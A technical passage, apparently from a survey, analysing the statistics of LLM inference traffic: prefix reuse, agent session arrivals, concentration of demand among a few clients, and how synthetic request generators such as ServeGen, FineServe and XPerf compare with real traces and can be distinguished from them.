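High reuse doesn't prove that a stream contains conversations. In Alibaba's business API trace, single-turn requests accounted for 97% of cache hits, because programs put the same system prompt at the start of every request. Chen and colleagues compared WildChat with RAGBench, a collection of questions to be answered from supplied documents. With an unlimited cache, reuse would be nearly equal, at 74% for WildChat and 71% for RAGBench. WildChat's reuse came mostly from conversation history, with an average of 2.3 turns per conversation, while RAGBench's came mostly from text shared across sessions.

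To distinguish these cases, an inspector needs hashed content as well as the number of cached tokens. Hashes also show how quickly the content of a stream changes. In the FreeInference trace, Liu, Yu and Yang compared the blocks of text that the service processed in different five-minute windows. Neighboring windows shared over 30% of their blocks, but windows more than two hours apart shared almost none, because most sessions had ended by then. System prompts lasted longer, in some cases for days. They made up 4.7% of distinct blocks but 18.4% of all accesses.

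### How sessions shape arrivals

Sessions also make arrival times depend on the server. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026) describes agent sessions as closed loops, because the next turn can't start until the server has finished the previous one. If λ sessions start per second and each has T turns, the average number of sessions in progress is

N = λ × T × (Z + R)

where Z is the average time for tools or thinking between turns and R is the average response time. With two new sessions per second, 20 turns each, and five seconds for both Z and R, 400 sessions are in progress. If responses slow to ten seconds, the number rises to 600, and every later turn arrives later than it would have on the faster server.

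The arrival times in an agent log thus depend partly on how fast the server was. If they are replayed unchanged on a slower server, a follow-up could arrive before the model has finished the answer that the follow-up is supposed to contain.

Turns that follow each other closely make a stream burstier, even if sessions start independently. When sessions start as a Poisson process and each has T turns, the index of dispersion in windows of length W is

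1 + (2/T) × the sum of (1 − d/W) over all pairs of turns less than W apart

where d is the time between the two turns of a pair. The result doesn't depend on how many sessions start per second.

| Sessions that start as a Poisson process | Index in one-minute windows |
|---|---|
| One request each | 1 |
| Three turns, 100 seconds apart | 1 |
| Three turns, 10 seconds apart | 2.6 |
| Twenty turns, 6 seconds apart | 8.4 |

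Human conversations with gaps of 100 seconds between turns barely affect burstiness at the one-minute scale, because no two turns of a session fall in the same minute. Agent sessions affect it strongly, even though each agent sends requests at a regular pace.

Xiang and colleagues tested how two ways of scaling up a real request stream affect its burstiness. They scaled up only the multi-turn requests from the DeepSeek-R1 workload, by a factor of about ten, to match the size of the full workload. In one version, they shortened all the gaps between requests by the same factor. In the other, they shortened only the gaps between the starts of conversations and kept the times between turns unchanged. The first version was highly bursty, while the second was even steadier than the original workload.

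Shortening every gap to simulate growth makes each user reply ten times faster. A user who took 100 seconds now takes ten, which is the change from the second row of the table to the third. When a service gains users, more conversations overlap, but people still need time to read and type. Keeping the inter-turn times also breaks up clumps of requests. If many conversations start at once, their later turns arrive at different times because users reply at different speeds, and about 70% of the requests in this experiment were later turns.

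This doesn't fully explain the burstiness of the first version, at least if Xiang and colleagues measured it by the CV of inter-arrival times, as they did elsewhere in the paper. Dividing every gap by ten also divides the standard deviation and the mean by ten, so the CV of the same requests doesn't change. The multi-turn requests must already have been uneven over longer periods, which the scaling compressed into a single measurement window. A generator still has to enlarge a stream by adding conversations, without speeding them up. The smoothing would probably be weaker for coding agents, because their turns follow within seconds and so stay close to the start of the session.

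### Machine pace in genuine demand

Many genuine requests arrive faster than any person could send them. On Chutes, about half of all repeat requests from the same user to the same model came within 0.1 seconds of the previous one, about 80% within ten seconds, and 99% within 15 minutes. The shortest gaps can't be the time between turns of a conversation, because a model rarely finishes an answer in a tenth of a second. They most likely come from programs that send requests in parallel. The typical gap between a user's requests also shrank toward early 2026, which Nixon and colleagues partly attribute to the spread of agents.

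Applications for office workers follow the same pattern. In the Microsoft 365 data, Arya and colleagues found that the Research application issued over 89% of the model calls they could classify, close to the 87% for GitHub Copilot's coding agent. Even in Chat, the least agent-like of the four applications, most calls happened without a new message from the user.

An inspector therefore can't use human pace to test whether a request stream is real. A rule that flagged streams with mostly sub-minute gaps would flag much of the traffic from coding agents. Looking for human pauses within each session would work little better, because at least half of the real sessions in TraceLab had no pause for a person to reply. The median session contained just one instruction from a developer, followed by the agent's own turns.

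The time between turns can help check what the operator says about its users. If the service is described as a chatbot for people, most gaps should be long enough to read an answer and type a reply. If it serves coding agents, the log should contain fast chains of turns, some of them separated by pauses of minutes or hours. But an agent practicing coding tasks during reinforcement learning also alternates between model calls and tools, so a fast chain looks much the same whether a customer or the operator's training software started it.

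## A few large clients and the patterns they cause

Many server logs record which client sent each request, and grouping requests by client helps explain the bursts and shifts in length in production traces. In some services, a few dozen clients send most of the requests, so one client's busy night can change the statistics of the whole stream.

### Clients, accounts and people

A log usually identifies a client, whether a person or an application, by its account, and accounts do not correspond neatly to people.

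| Who is behind the requests | What the log contains |
|---|---|
| One person typing into a chatbot | One small client |
| One developer whose coding agent makes hundreds of calls | One busy client |
| A company's chatbot with 50,000 users | One very large client |
| A company that spreads one job over 500 accounts | 500 small clients |

Chutes has clients of the third kind. According to Chutes' *Network Stats*, its user count leaves out people who reach it through other companies' services, such as OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many models. The 314,970 accounts in the Chutes trace could therefore represent far more people, but the trace doesn't show how many.

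Some logs have a field that helps with the second kind. The Alibaba traces in *SMetric* record whether a human or the agent triggered each request, so an analyst can separate a developer's instructions from the calls that followed. The field doesn't help with the other two kinds because it doesn't show how many people or companies an account represents.

### Splitting the stream by sender

Client decomposition starts by sorting the requests into one stream per client. The analyst then measures each client's request rate, the CV of its inter-arrival times, and its average prompt and output lengths. Repeating the measurements every hour shows which of these change over time.

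Small clients can dominate an unweighted distribution across clients because there are so many of them. Suppose one client sends 91% of the requests, in bursts with a CV of 3, while nine others send 1% each with a CV of 1. Ninety percent of the clients are not bursty, but they send only 9% of the requests. Xiang and colleagues therefore weight each client by its rate when they plot these distributions.

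Even with that weighting, they found wide differences between clients in burstiness and length. Nixon and colleagues found that the Chutes accounts also differ widely. Most have longer median prompts than outputs, but some consistently send short prompts while others send very long ones. A single "typical client" would describe neither service well.

### How concentrated demand is

M-small, Alibaba's cheapest general-purpose model in the ServeGen study, had 2,412 clients over 48 hours, and 29 of them sent 90% of the requests. If traffic in those two days matched the monthly average of about 296 requests per second, the 29 averaged about nine requests per second each, and the other 2,383 averaged one every 80 seconds each.

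Other Alibaba workloads are also concentrated, but to very different degrees.

| Workload | Share of clients or users | Share of requests they sent |
|---|---|---|
| M-small | 29 of 2,412 (1.2%) | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 25,913 (0.04%) | 50% |
| Business API trace | 15% | 90% |
| Chat trace | 19% | 50% |
| Chat trace | 72% | 90% |

The last three rows come from Wang and colleagues, who used one representative day from each trace. Demand is spread most evenly across clients in chat, since a person can type only so many messages in a day and a program can send far more.

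Xiang and colleagues describe demand for DeepSeek-R1 as less concentrated than in their other workloads, based on the whole distribution. The percentages in the table don't show whether this is true, because the ten largest M-small clients could have sent anywhere from 31% to nearly 90% of its requests. The percentage of clients also depends on the length of the record, because a longer record includes more occasional users, who raise the number of clients but add little traffic.

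On Chutes, relatively few accounts send most of the traffic for most models, including many of the busiest. Anthropic's traffic may be similarly concentrated, though its own service is missing from the published traces. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) reports from the company's prospectus that two unnamed customers each provided 12% of its revenue in 2025. Revenue is only a rough guide to requests, because prices differ between models and long requests cost more than short ones.

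Concentration also limits how much a large stream smooths out the ups and downs of its clients. Suppose the clients' rates vary independently, each with a standard deviation of v times its mean. If client i sends a share sᵢ of all requests, the standard deviation of the total rate, divided by its mean, is

v × √(s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

With v = 50% and 2,412 equal clients, the total rate varies by only 1%. If 29 equal clients send 90% of the requests instead, it varies by 8.4%, and by more if the 29 differ in size. Nearly all of this variation comes from the 29, so adding thousands of small clients would barely reduce it. This may be one reason many busy models on Chutes still have bursty arrivals.

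### Steady habits and changing rates

Xiang and colleagues followed the four largest M-small clients, which they call A to D, over the 48 hours. Apart from their request rates, the clients were stable. The burstiness of B, C and D stayed mostly the same, and A's changed only in the early mornings, when it sent very few requests. The hourly average lengths of A's and D's prompts and outputs barely changed.

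Client A shows how one client's changing request rate can affect the whole workload. A's requests are bursty, and its rate peaked on Tuesday night, at about the same time as a burst in the overall M-small workload. A's prompts are shorter than average. Its rate rose between hours 1 and 9 of the record, and the workload's average prompt became shorter over roughly the same period. A's growing share of the requests could have lowered the average even if no client changed its prompts.

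Xiang and colleagues call this explanation a causal model, but the match in timing doesn't rule out a change in another client at the same hours. Deleting A's requests from the log and repeating the measurements would test the explanation directly. If A was the cause, most of the Tuesday burst and the morning fall in prompt length should disappear.

In the image workload, which has 1,036 clients, image tokens per second rose abruptly nine hours into the record while text tokens per second stayed constant. At that moment, the large client that sent only images of about 1,200 tokens increased its request rate. A general rise in demand would probably have raised the text load as well.

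Two days of data are too few to establish that clients keep their habits for months. Nixon and colleagues show that one heavy Chutes account used the same small set of models throughout a 30-day period, which suggests that some habits last longer than two days. Another heavy account in the same comparison was much less regular.

### Why rate and prompt length change together

If each client i has a rate λᵢ(t) and a constant average prompt length Lᵢ, the average prompt length of the whole stream is

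L(t) = [λ₁(t)L₁ + λ₂(t)L₂ + …] / [λ₁(t) + λ₂(t) + …]

The same rates determine the total number of requests and the average length, so a surge from one client usually changes both.

Suppose a chatbot sends 60 requests per second, with prompts averaging 2,000 tokens. A second client, a program that sorts customer emails, sends 20 per second, with prompts averaging 400 tokens. For ten minutes of every hour, the email program sends 140 per second.

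| | Quiet 50 minutes | Surge of 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, requests per second | 60 | 60 |
| Email program, requests per second | 20 | 140 |
| Total, requests per second | 80 | 200 |
| Average prompt | 1,600 tokens | 880 tokens |
| Prompt tokens per second | 128,000 | 176,000 |

The total rate rises by 150% and the average prompt gets 45% shorter, so the server has only 37.5% more prompt tokens to process.

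Suppose someone imitates this stream by copying its arrival times and drawing each prompt length at random from the whole hour's prompts. The average prompt is then about 1,360 tokens in both quiet periods and surges. The imitation has 272,000 prompt tokens per second during the surge, 55% too many, and 108,800 in the quiet period, 15% too few. An analyst who checked arrival times and prompt lengths separately would miss the error, because the request rate and the overall distribution of lengths are both correct.

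Xiang and colleagues looked for this coupling in real traffic. They divided three-hour periods into three-second windows and plotted the average length in each window against its request rate. They then resampled the same workloads both as a whole and client by client. Resampling as a whole mostly lost the relationship between rate and length, even when the total rate was allowed to change over time, and in stable periods it also produced too narrow a range of rates. Resampling by client came much closer to the original on both counts. This favors their account of Client A over a coincidence in timing, because resampling by client reproduced the patterns across many workloads.

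Whether the average prompt gets longer or shorter as the request rate rises depends on which client is surging. If the email program's prompts averaged 8,000 tokens instead of 400, the surge would raise the average prompt length from 3,500 tokens to 6,200. If they averaged 2,000 tokens, like the chatbot's, the rate would still rise by 150% but the average length would not change. A genuine stream can therefore show no relationship between request rate and prompt length, particularly if it comes from one application or from many similar clients.

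### Scheduled jobs, model routers and synchronized accounts

The Chutes trace contains several patterns that an inspector might not expect from real customers. Nixon and colleagues plotted 30 days of activity for two heavy accounts and two popular models. Each account's plot has a row for every model it used, and each model's plot has a row for every account that used it. The four plots show that these patterns occur in a production service, but not how common they are.

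One heavy account used certain models at recurring times, and several users of one popular model sent requests at regular intervals. Nixon and colleagues attribute these patterns to daily routines or scheduled jobs.

A scheduled job can make a stream look both too bursty and too regular. If a program sends exactly 3,000 requests in the first minute of every hour, on top of a Poisson stream of ten requests per second, the index of dispersion in one-minute windows is about 228, far above the Poisson value of 1. In one-hour windows it is 0.92, because every hour contains the same 3,000 extra requests. Removing this client returns the index to 1 at both scales.

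The second heavy account spent most of the month on a few models but briefly used many others. Nixon and colleagues find this plausible because customers can build model routers, programs that choose a model for each request. In the records of just one of those other models, the account would look like a new client that sent some requests and soon stopped.

The other popular model had little activity early in the month. Around mid-month, many accounts became active within the same period and sent requests at similar times. Nixon and colleagues suggest that related accounts or coordinated applications may be responsible, for example if a customer spreads its traffic over several accounts to stay under the platform's limits. A price cut or a mention in the news could also bring in many unrelated users at once. We can use the trace to compare these explanations, because prompt and output lengths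 should be more similar across accounts running the same application than across unrelated newcomers.

Decomposition by account can miss coordination completely, since each account may look ordinary by itself. Suppose 500 accounts have hourly counts with equal variance, and the correlation between any two accounts is 0.02. The variance of the total is then

1 + 499 × 0.02 ≈ 11

times what it would be if the accounts were independent. To detect a correlation of 0.02 between one pair of accounts, an analyst would need about 10,000 hourly counts, or more than a year of data. The combined effect on the total is much easier to see. Resampling each account independently would remove it, however accurately the resampling reproduced the individual accounts.

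Large-scale coordination also occurs outside Chutes. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on its answers. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges. In one of the three campaigns, the accounts had synchronized traffic, identical patterns and shared payment methods. An analysis that grouped requests by account would count the three companies as thousands of small clients.

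An inspector who expected independent people could easily mistake any of these patterns for forgery. Synchronized accounts are especially easy to misread, because a single program may indeed control them, but it may belong to a customer rather than the operator. In the Anthropic case, the requests came from outside the company, so they were genuine demand, even though the customers allegedly broke its rules and wanted the answers for training.

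Anthropic used more than traffic patterns to identify those customers. It says it traced the campaigns using network addresses, request metadata and evidence about infrastructure, in some cases with confirmation from industry partners. An inspector who finds synchronized accounts would need similar evidence to learn whether a customer or the operator controls them.

### Who assigns the identifiers

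The client identifiers in a log come from the operator. Xiang and colleagues took their data from Alibaba's own log store, and the users in the Chutes trace are anonymized. In the traces Wang and colleagues studied, the operator replaced each user identifier with a randomly chosen one. These researchers had little reason to suspect the operators of inventing clients, but an inspector has to consider that possibility.

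Even accurate identifiers don't show who holds an account. An operator could give its own training software an account, and the software might send requests of steady length at a changing rate, as Client A does. Client decomposition would count the software as another large client.

Hashed content provides a partial check on the identifiers. Wang and colleagues found that prompts rarely reused text from another user's prompts. Random identifiers would often put prompts with the same opening under different clients. The check is weaker for coding agents, whose frameworks can give many customers the same template. It also shows only that similar requests have the same label, not who owns the account.

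Concentration does make it easier to check the customers themselves. For a service like M-small, an inspector could cover 90% of the requests by asking 29 account holders for their own records. Covering 90% of the requests in Alibaba's chat trace would mean asking 72% of the users, so the inspector would have to rely on a random sample. If one of the large clients is a service like OpenRouter, the inspector would also have to check the owners of the accounts listed in its records.

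## How synthetic generators build a stream and how close they come

Engineers test serving software with artificial request streams because most companies keep their real traffic private and a new service doesn't have any yet. All the published generators were built for this purpose. When their makers test them at all, they mostly check whether a server slows down about as much under artificial load as under real load. That isn't enough to identify an artificial stream, since a stream can load a server realistically and still have obvious statistical faults.

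### Poisson arrivals with borrowed prompts

The simplest common method sends randomly chosen prompts from a public dataset at times drawn from a Poisson process. The dataset is often ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users shared online. Xiang and colleagues call this the naive approach and say that many studies of serving systems use it.

The resulting stream has a constant rate and no clients. Its prompts are also shorter than those in agent traffic. *AgentPerfBench* (Lau, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 187 prompt tokens for single requests based on ShareGPT, compared with 9,995 per request for a coding agent working through a standard set of programming tasks. Some benchmarks are even simpler. InferenceX, a public comparison of AI hardware, fills its prompts with random tokens at fixed lengths.

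Other researchers have taken arrival times from a different kind of service, such as Azure Functions, which runs small programs on demand. To test this substitute, Wang and colleagues sped up 2,000 requests from BurstGPT by a factor of ten, rescaled a Functions trace to the same average of 0.326 requests per second, and sent each stream to the same server. Average latency was higher with BurstGPT's arrivals, which were burstier. Average throughput was also higher, which is odd because both streams lasted 6,126 seconds. The BurstGPT stream may have contained more tokens, in which case burstiness explains only part of the difference in latency.

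### Gaps refitted every 20 minutes

BurstGPT-Perf, the benchmark that Wang and colleagues released with their trace, has two modes, one of which multiplies every timestamp in the trace by a constant. This preserves the order of the requests but rescales every interval, including the daily cycle and the pauses within conversations.

In the modeled mode, the program draws the gaps between requests from a Gamma distribution and resets its two parameters every 20 minutes to values fitted to the trace. It draws each prompt length from a Zipf distribution and picks a text of that length from a pool of public conversations. The model under test determines the output length.

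Changing the parameters lets the stream follow slow swings, including a daily cycle. But the gaps between requests are independent within each 20-minute window, so the stream lacks busy and quiet spells of a few minutes even if the CV of its gaps is right.

Wang and colleagues don't compare the modeled stream with the trace. They also call β a rate in one place and a scale in another. With their starting values of α = 0.5 and β = 2, the two readings differ fourfold in requests per second, so anyone comparing results from BurstGPT-Perf would have to check which one the code uses. One caption links a larger α to burstier traffic, but the text correctly gives CV = 1/√α, which implies the opposite.

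### One stream per model

FineServe, the generator that Zhang and colleagues released with their marketplace trace, builds a separate stream for each model and then merges them. It draws each stream's arrival times from Gamma distributions fitted to five-minute windows, and adds the negative binomial counts for small dense models. For each request, it draws a prompt length from a log-normal distribution, uses a fitted curve to find the median output length for that prompt length, and adds random variation. Users can choose a mix of tasks, which changes the length distributions.

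This design can reproduce the differences between models that Zhang and colleagues found, such as outputs that get shorter for long prompts in small dense models. Its random variation is less realistic, because the appendix specifies a normal distribution, which is symmetric, while real output lengths have a long upper tail. For small dense models with long prompts, the fitted median is 165 tokens. If the standard deviation were 100, one output in twenty would have a negative length, and very long outputs would almost never occur.

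To validate the generator, Zhang and colleagues produced 1,000 requests for each architecture group and plotted the number per second next to a replay of the real trace. They judged by eye that the two were similar in intensity, burst frequency and fluctuation. The comparison covers arrivals but not lengths. It is also short, since even at one request per second, 1,000 requests last less than 17 minutes, or about three of the model's five-minute windows. Zhang and colleagues say they aimed only to approximate the arrival dynamics at a coarse time scale, and a plot may be enough for that. But their trace is public, so anyone could run a longer test with a numerical distance.

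FineServe has no clients or sessions, because the trace contains no identifiers for either.

### One stream per client

ServeGen applies the same idea to clients. Xiang and colleagues had found that a few large clients cause most of the shifts in Alibaba's traffic, so they built each artificial stream from clients in these steps:

1. The user sets the number of clients and the total request rate, which can vary over time.
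2. ServeGen gives each client an arrival pattern and a set of request data, such as prompt lengths. These come from a pool of profiles based on real Alibaba clients, or from the user.
3. It scales the clients' rates to add up to the total. If three clients normally send 6, 3 and 1 requests per second and the user wants 20, they send 12, 6 and 2.
4. It draws arrival times and request data for each client separately. Requests in the same conversation get a shared history.
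5. It merges the clients' requests into one stream.

Scaling in step 3 speeds up each client without adding more, so a user who wants to imitate a larger service should raise the number of clients as well as the rate.

Xiang and colleagues' main test of ServeGen was the comparison described in the previous section, which they ran on three general-purpose language workloads, the image workload and DeepSeek-R1. They gave ServeGen the real clients and the real total rate. Resampling by client kept most of the link between request rate and average length in three-second windows, while resampling the whole workload lost most of it. Both methods matched the overall statistics of each three-hour period, including its length distributions.

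The client-based version was closer to the real workload in every plot. Resampling the whole workload produced request rates that varied too little in stable periods, probably because drawing the gaps between requests independently breaks up runs of short gaps.

The plots are persuasive for the busiest workloads but less so for the others, because short windows with few requests are noisy. If the standard deviation of lengths is twice their mean, chance alone moves the average length in a three-second window by about 4% for the medium-sized language model (about 2,430 requests per window at its average rate), 24% for DeepSeek-R1 (about 69 requests) and 35% for the image workload (about 32). A generator could be substantially wrong about the last two without the error showing in a scatter plot. Xiang and colleagues give no numerical measure of the match.

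A bigger limitation is that ServeGen's clients came from the same workloads that the test used. The test is good evidence that individual clients' behavior is enough to rebuild a workload they have already sent, but it is no evidence that the client pool can produce a realistic stream for another company or a later month. For that, ServeGen would have to draw clients at random, and the result would depend heavily on which clients it drew because demand is so concentrated. If it picked 100 of the cheapest language model's 2,412 clients uniformly, it would have a 29% chance of missing all 29 clients that send 90% of the requests.

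Outsiders can't repeat the test because Alibaba hasn't released the requests. Nixon and colleagues released the Chutes trace partly because some earlier studies had published generators instead of full traces. The Chutes trace identifies clients, so researchers could use it for an independent test by fitting client profiles to one month and comparing them with the next.

### How many servers a workload needs

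Xiang and colleagues also tested ServeGen by using it to plan capacity. Their real workload was ten minutes of requests to Alibaba's largest general-purpose model, 30,000 in all. They generated streams with ServeGen and by whole-workload resampling, and used each method's streams to measure the highest rate one server could handle without missing its latency targets. They divided the real rate of 50 requests per second by that maximum to estimate how many servers to provide, then ran the real workload to see how many it needed.

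The final version of the paper, for the NSDI 2026 conference, gives detailed numbers for one pair of 99th-percentile latency targets: 2.25 seconds to the first token and 0.5 seconds between tokens.

| Basis for planning | Servers | Implied requests per second per server |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-workload resampling | 12 | 4.2 |
| ServeGen | 25 | 2.0 |
| Real workload (derived) | 24 | 2.1 |

Both artificial streams were meant to match the real one in their overall statistics, so the twofold error from whole-workload resampling must come mostly from the order of requests and which ones arrive together. This is strong evidence that such structure affects server performance, but weaker evidence that ServeGen reproduces it correctly, because latency depends on both arrivals and lengths, and an error in one can cancel an error in the other. The main result also comes from only ten minutes of one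 workload.

In another experiment, Xiang and colleagues divided eight servers between prefill and decode. With ServeGen's stream, two servers for prefill and six for decode worked best under two of three sets of latency targets, but that division ranked lower with whole-workload resampling. The choice of generator can therefore change an engineering decision. Because they did not report running the real workload, we can't tell which generator was right.

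ServeGen acknowledges that it did not study requests that depend on tool calls, so agents are largely missing. It also acknowledges that it did not analyze prefix reuse, because confidentiality rules barred access to the prompts. Its generator gives the turns of a conversation a shared history, but nobody has published a comparison of the resulting reuse with that of real traffic.

### Artificial agent sessions

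Lau and colleagues tested how much the repeated text in a session matters. Their generator draws the number of turns, and the prompt and output lengths at each turn, from distributions fitted to recorded agent runs, then fills the prompts with artificial tokens. They compared artificial coding sessions with a replay of the recorded ones on the same model, chip and settings, and measured the error in the total time late turns took.

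| Artificial coding sessions | Error on late turns |
|---|---|
| Each session opens with its own text | 31.1% |
| The same, with the server's prefix cache turned off | 11.7% |
| All sessions open with the same 1,024 tokens | 3.2% |

Real sessions of one agent share an opening, which the server processes once and then reuses. The generator therefore had to reproduce this opening as well as match the token counts. Caching can't explain all of the error, because an error of 11.7% remained without it. The shared opening may have partly compensated for some other mismatch.

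This test measures a server's speed and is of little use for studying arrival times. The benchmark keeps a fixed number of requests in progress and sends a new one whenever another finishes, so arrival times depend on how fast the server is. Real services don't hold the number of requests in progress fixed. The recorded sessions also came from standard test tasks rather than from customers.

*Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* describes a generator with more varied sessions. An agent can call tools in loops, call several at once, or start sub-agents that work in parallel and report back. The generator draws sizes and waiting times from statistical distributions and bases the text on a chosen theme, such as changing code. It writes its sessions in the format the software uses for recorded ones, so the same code processes both when engineers compare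 them.

### Replaying a stored trace

Replay sends stored requests again instead of modeling them. If it keeps the recorded times and lengths, every statistic of those fields stays the same. Any data missing from the trace must be supplied separately. For example, a trace without text needs substitute prompts, which may not repeat text across requests as the originals did.

Replaying requests at their recorded times can distort the load when one request depends on another. Suppose an agent's first answer took ten seconds and a tool then ran for two, so the next request arrived at 12 seconds. On a server twice as fast, the answer is ready after five seconds and the next request should arrive at seven. A replay that follows the recorded times still sends it at 12, so the server looks less busy than it would be with a real agent.

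*Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) solves this by recording what each request had to wait for. The paper's software, XPerf, logs the tokens of every model call and the duration of every tool call. It infers that one step depends on another if the earlier step finished before the later one started, and it uses the structure of the agent's program to avoid linking unrelated parallel tasks. During replay, each model call starts as soon as the steps it depends on are complete, and each tool call becomes a pause of the recorded length. XPerf also makes the server generate exactly the recorded number of tokens.

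When XPerf replayed tasks from eight agent applications one at a time, the tasks' running times were within 3% of the originals on average. In a two-hour test with many tasks running at once, total queueing time differed from the original by 2.9%.

These replay errors are much smaller than the difference between two real runs of the same work. Wang, Zhou and colleagues ran a coding agent twice on the same tasks, with the same arrival times and random seed. The number of model calls per task differed by 12.9 on average, or 76% of the mean (the paper's introduction gives 70%). Total queueing time was 65% lower in the second run. An agent's next step depends on what the model writes, so a small early difference can change the steps that follow.

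Even in an exact replay, the cached share and output times in the log depend on the server. XPerf sends the original tokens, which preserves the opportunities for prefix reuse, but the server can reuse only what is still in memory. For the coding agent, the cached share was 91% at low request rates and below 4% at high ones.

XPerf can also start the recorded tasks at new times drawn from a Poisson process. This combines realistic chains of requests inside each task with a very simple model of when tasks begin. BurstGPT-Perf and FineServe also offer replay, but neither tracks dependencies between requests.

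### Generators that learn from examples

In other fields, researchers have trained neural networks to generate traces directly, without first choosing a Gamma or log-normal distribution. In *Large Language Models as Realistic Microservice Trace Generators*, Kim, Ravula and colleagues (2025) did this for microservices, the small programs that together handle one request to a large website. They trained a language model on 1.36 million records from Alibaba. Each record is a tree that shows which program called which and when.

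A generator can get the overall frequencies nearly right and still produce individual records that could not exist. One study compared the frequency of the most popular calls in 50,000 artificial call trees with that in real ones. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical frequencies, was 0.16 for the study's own model and 3.84 for an older generator that samples from fitted probabilities. It was 0.11 for a simpler language model that treats each tree as a flat table. But when asked for trees with more than 15 calls, the simpler model got fewer than a quarter right, with errors such as impossible start and finish times.

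Kim and colleagues' model generates each tree separately, so it cannot represent how one user's request follows another. It does not cover bursts, rhythms or sessions. Kim and colleagues leave series of trees to future work.

*NetSSM* (Chu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) generates network packets with a state-space model, a neural network that processes a sequence step by step and keeps a running summary of it. This lets it learn from long connections. A classifier trained only on NetSSM's artificial packets identified the application behind real traffic with 97% accuracy, while classifiers trained on packets from two earlier generators reached at most 16%.

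NetSSM builds a stream without learning when packets arrive. It draws the gaps between packets at random from a real recording, so their distribution is right but their order is unrelated to events. A long gap from traffic with a distant server can end up between packets sent by two computers in the same building. Chu and colleagues tried adding a component to predict each gap from the two latest packets, but its predictions drifted toward the average, even when they trained it to emphasize rare long gaps. They suspect that the gaps depend on things a packet record doesn't contain, such as distance and broken links.

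Request streams have a similar problem, since a pause between turns may depend on a person's lunch break or a tool's running time. A learned generator would have an advantage where the log records the cause, for example in a field that distinguishes agents' requests from people's.

NetSSM also had trouble with rare events. Its synthetic Netflix sessions resembled real ones in the typical size of video downloads but missed the extremes. Traffic volume over a session had a correlation of 0.52 with the real session for Netflix and 0.31 for YouTube. The synthetic YouTube sessions often included small connections that real sessions lack.

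### Which properties have passed a test

The table covers the generators of LLM requests. "Untested" means none of the tests described above covered the property. "J" marks a judgement made without a direct test, based on how the generators work.

| Property | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Daily and weekly rhythm | Only with added structure | J: the user must supply a rate curve, fitted parameters for each period or a stored trace; ServeGen's test periods lasted three hours |
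| Drift over months | Untested | J: a generator with fixed length distributions would miss it |
| Request rate from second to second | Reproduced | ServeGen in three-second windows; FineServe by eye, for 1,000 requests per group |
| Bursts that last minutes or hours | Untested | J: independent gaps lose them unless the rate also changes |
| Several requests in one millisecond | Untested | FineServe models them, but its test counted requests per second |
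| Overall distribution of lengths | Reproduced by design | ServeGen's test matched it before the comparison began |
| Output length for a given prompt length | Untested | FineServe has a fitted curve |
| Reasoning and answer lengths within one request | Untested | ServeGen's test compared only their averages |
| Spikes from templates | Untested | FineServe models them for some tasks |
| Growing prompts and prefix reuse | Only with added structure | Latency was realistic once sessions shared an opening, or when XPerf replayed the recorded tokens |
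| Time between an agent's turns | Only with added structure | XPerf, with recorded dependencies and tool times |
| Time between a person's turns | Only with added structure | J: ServeGen can keep recorded pauses, but its makers tested only their effect on burstiness |
| A few clients that send most requests | Only with added structure | J: real client profiles preserve this; random draws from the pool are untested |
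| Rate and length that change together | Only with added structure | ServeGen, with the workload's own clients; whole-workload resampling lost most of the link |
| Clients that act in concert | Untested | J: drawing each client separately removes any coordination that the total rate doesn't impose |

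## Tests that separate synthetic streams from real ones

To determine whether a stream is real, an inspector needs real traces for comparison and tests with known error rates. The performance tests that engineers use on generators can't establish this.

### A definition of realism

Calling a stream realistic means little without naming the traces and tests behind the claim. Let d_t(S) be the distance of stream S from a reference set under test t. S is realistic relative to that reference set and a family of tests if

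d_t(S) ≤ c_t for every test t in the family

where c_t is a threshold that genuine streams of the same kind rarely exceed.

Whether a synthetic stream passes can depend on the real traffic it is compared with and on which tests are used. A constant-rate Poisson stream could pass a test of burstiness in five-minute windows against Alibaba's DeepSeek-R1 traffic, which is nearly Poisson at that scale. It would fail the same test against traffic to the company's largest general-purpose model on a bursty Monday. It would also fail against the DeepSeek-R1 traffic if the tests included requests per hour, which rise and fall over the day.

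Synthetic inputs of the right length can be good enough for measuring a model's speed, even if they are easy to tell apart from users' requests. *Meta-Metrics and Best Practices for System-Level Inference Performance Benchmarking* (2025) compared a model's speed on synthetic and real inputs of 1,024 and 16,384 tokens, in batches of 1 to 128, and found minimal differences.

*Architectural Selection Framework for Synthetic Network Traffic* (Ammara, Ding and Tutschku, 2025) compares the fidelity and utility of twelve generators of network records. Fidelity is how closely the synthetic records match the structure, correlations and distributions of real ones. Utility is how well they serve a practical task such as detecting attacks. Some statistical methods had high utility but poor fidelity. Random oversampling, for example, repeats the records of rare attacks, which can help a detector learn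 those attacks but makes them far more common than in real traffic.

### Testing one property at a time

The simplest tests compare a single property, such as prompt length. With a million independent requests in each sample, the 5% threshold for the KS distance from the first section is about 0.0019. Two samples of real traffic from the same day can differ by more than that. In one Alibaba workload, the average prompt was 13% longer in the afternoon than at midnight. If prompt lengths were log-normal with σ = 1.5 and all of them grew by 13%, the KS distance would be 0.033, about 17 times the threshold.

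Small samples cause the opposite problem. With 100 requests on each side, the threshold is 0.19, so a poor imitation could pass. In another field, *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that check citations, compared synthetic false citations with real ones by title length, number of authors and year, and found no significant difference for six of nine types. The paper does not call the two sets equivalent, because a nonsignificant result can mean either that the data are similar or that there are too few of them.

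An equivalence test assumes that the suspect stream differs from real traffic unless the data show otherwise. The inspector first chooses the largest distance that would count as similar, such as one that 95% of pairs of genuine days stay within. The stream passes only if the data rule out a larger distance. A short log would therefore fail for lack of evidence, which would let it pass an ordinary test for a difference.

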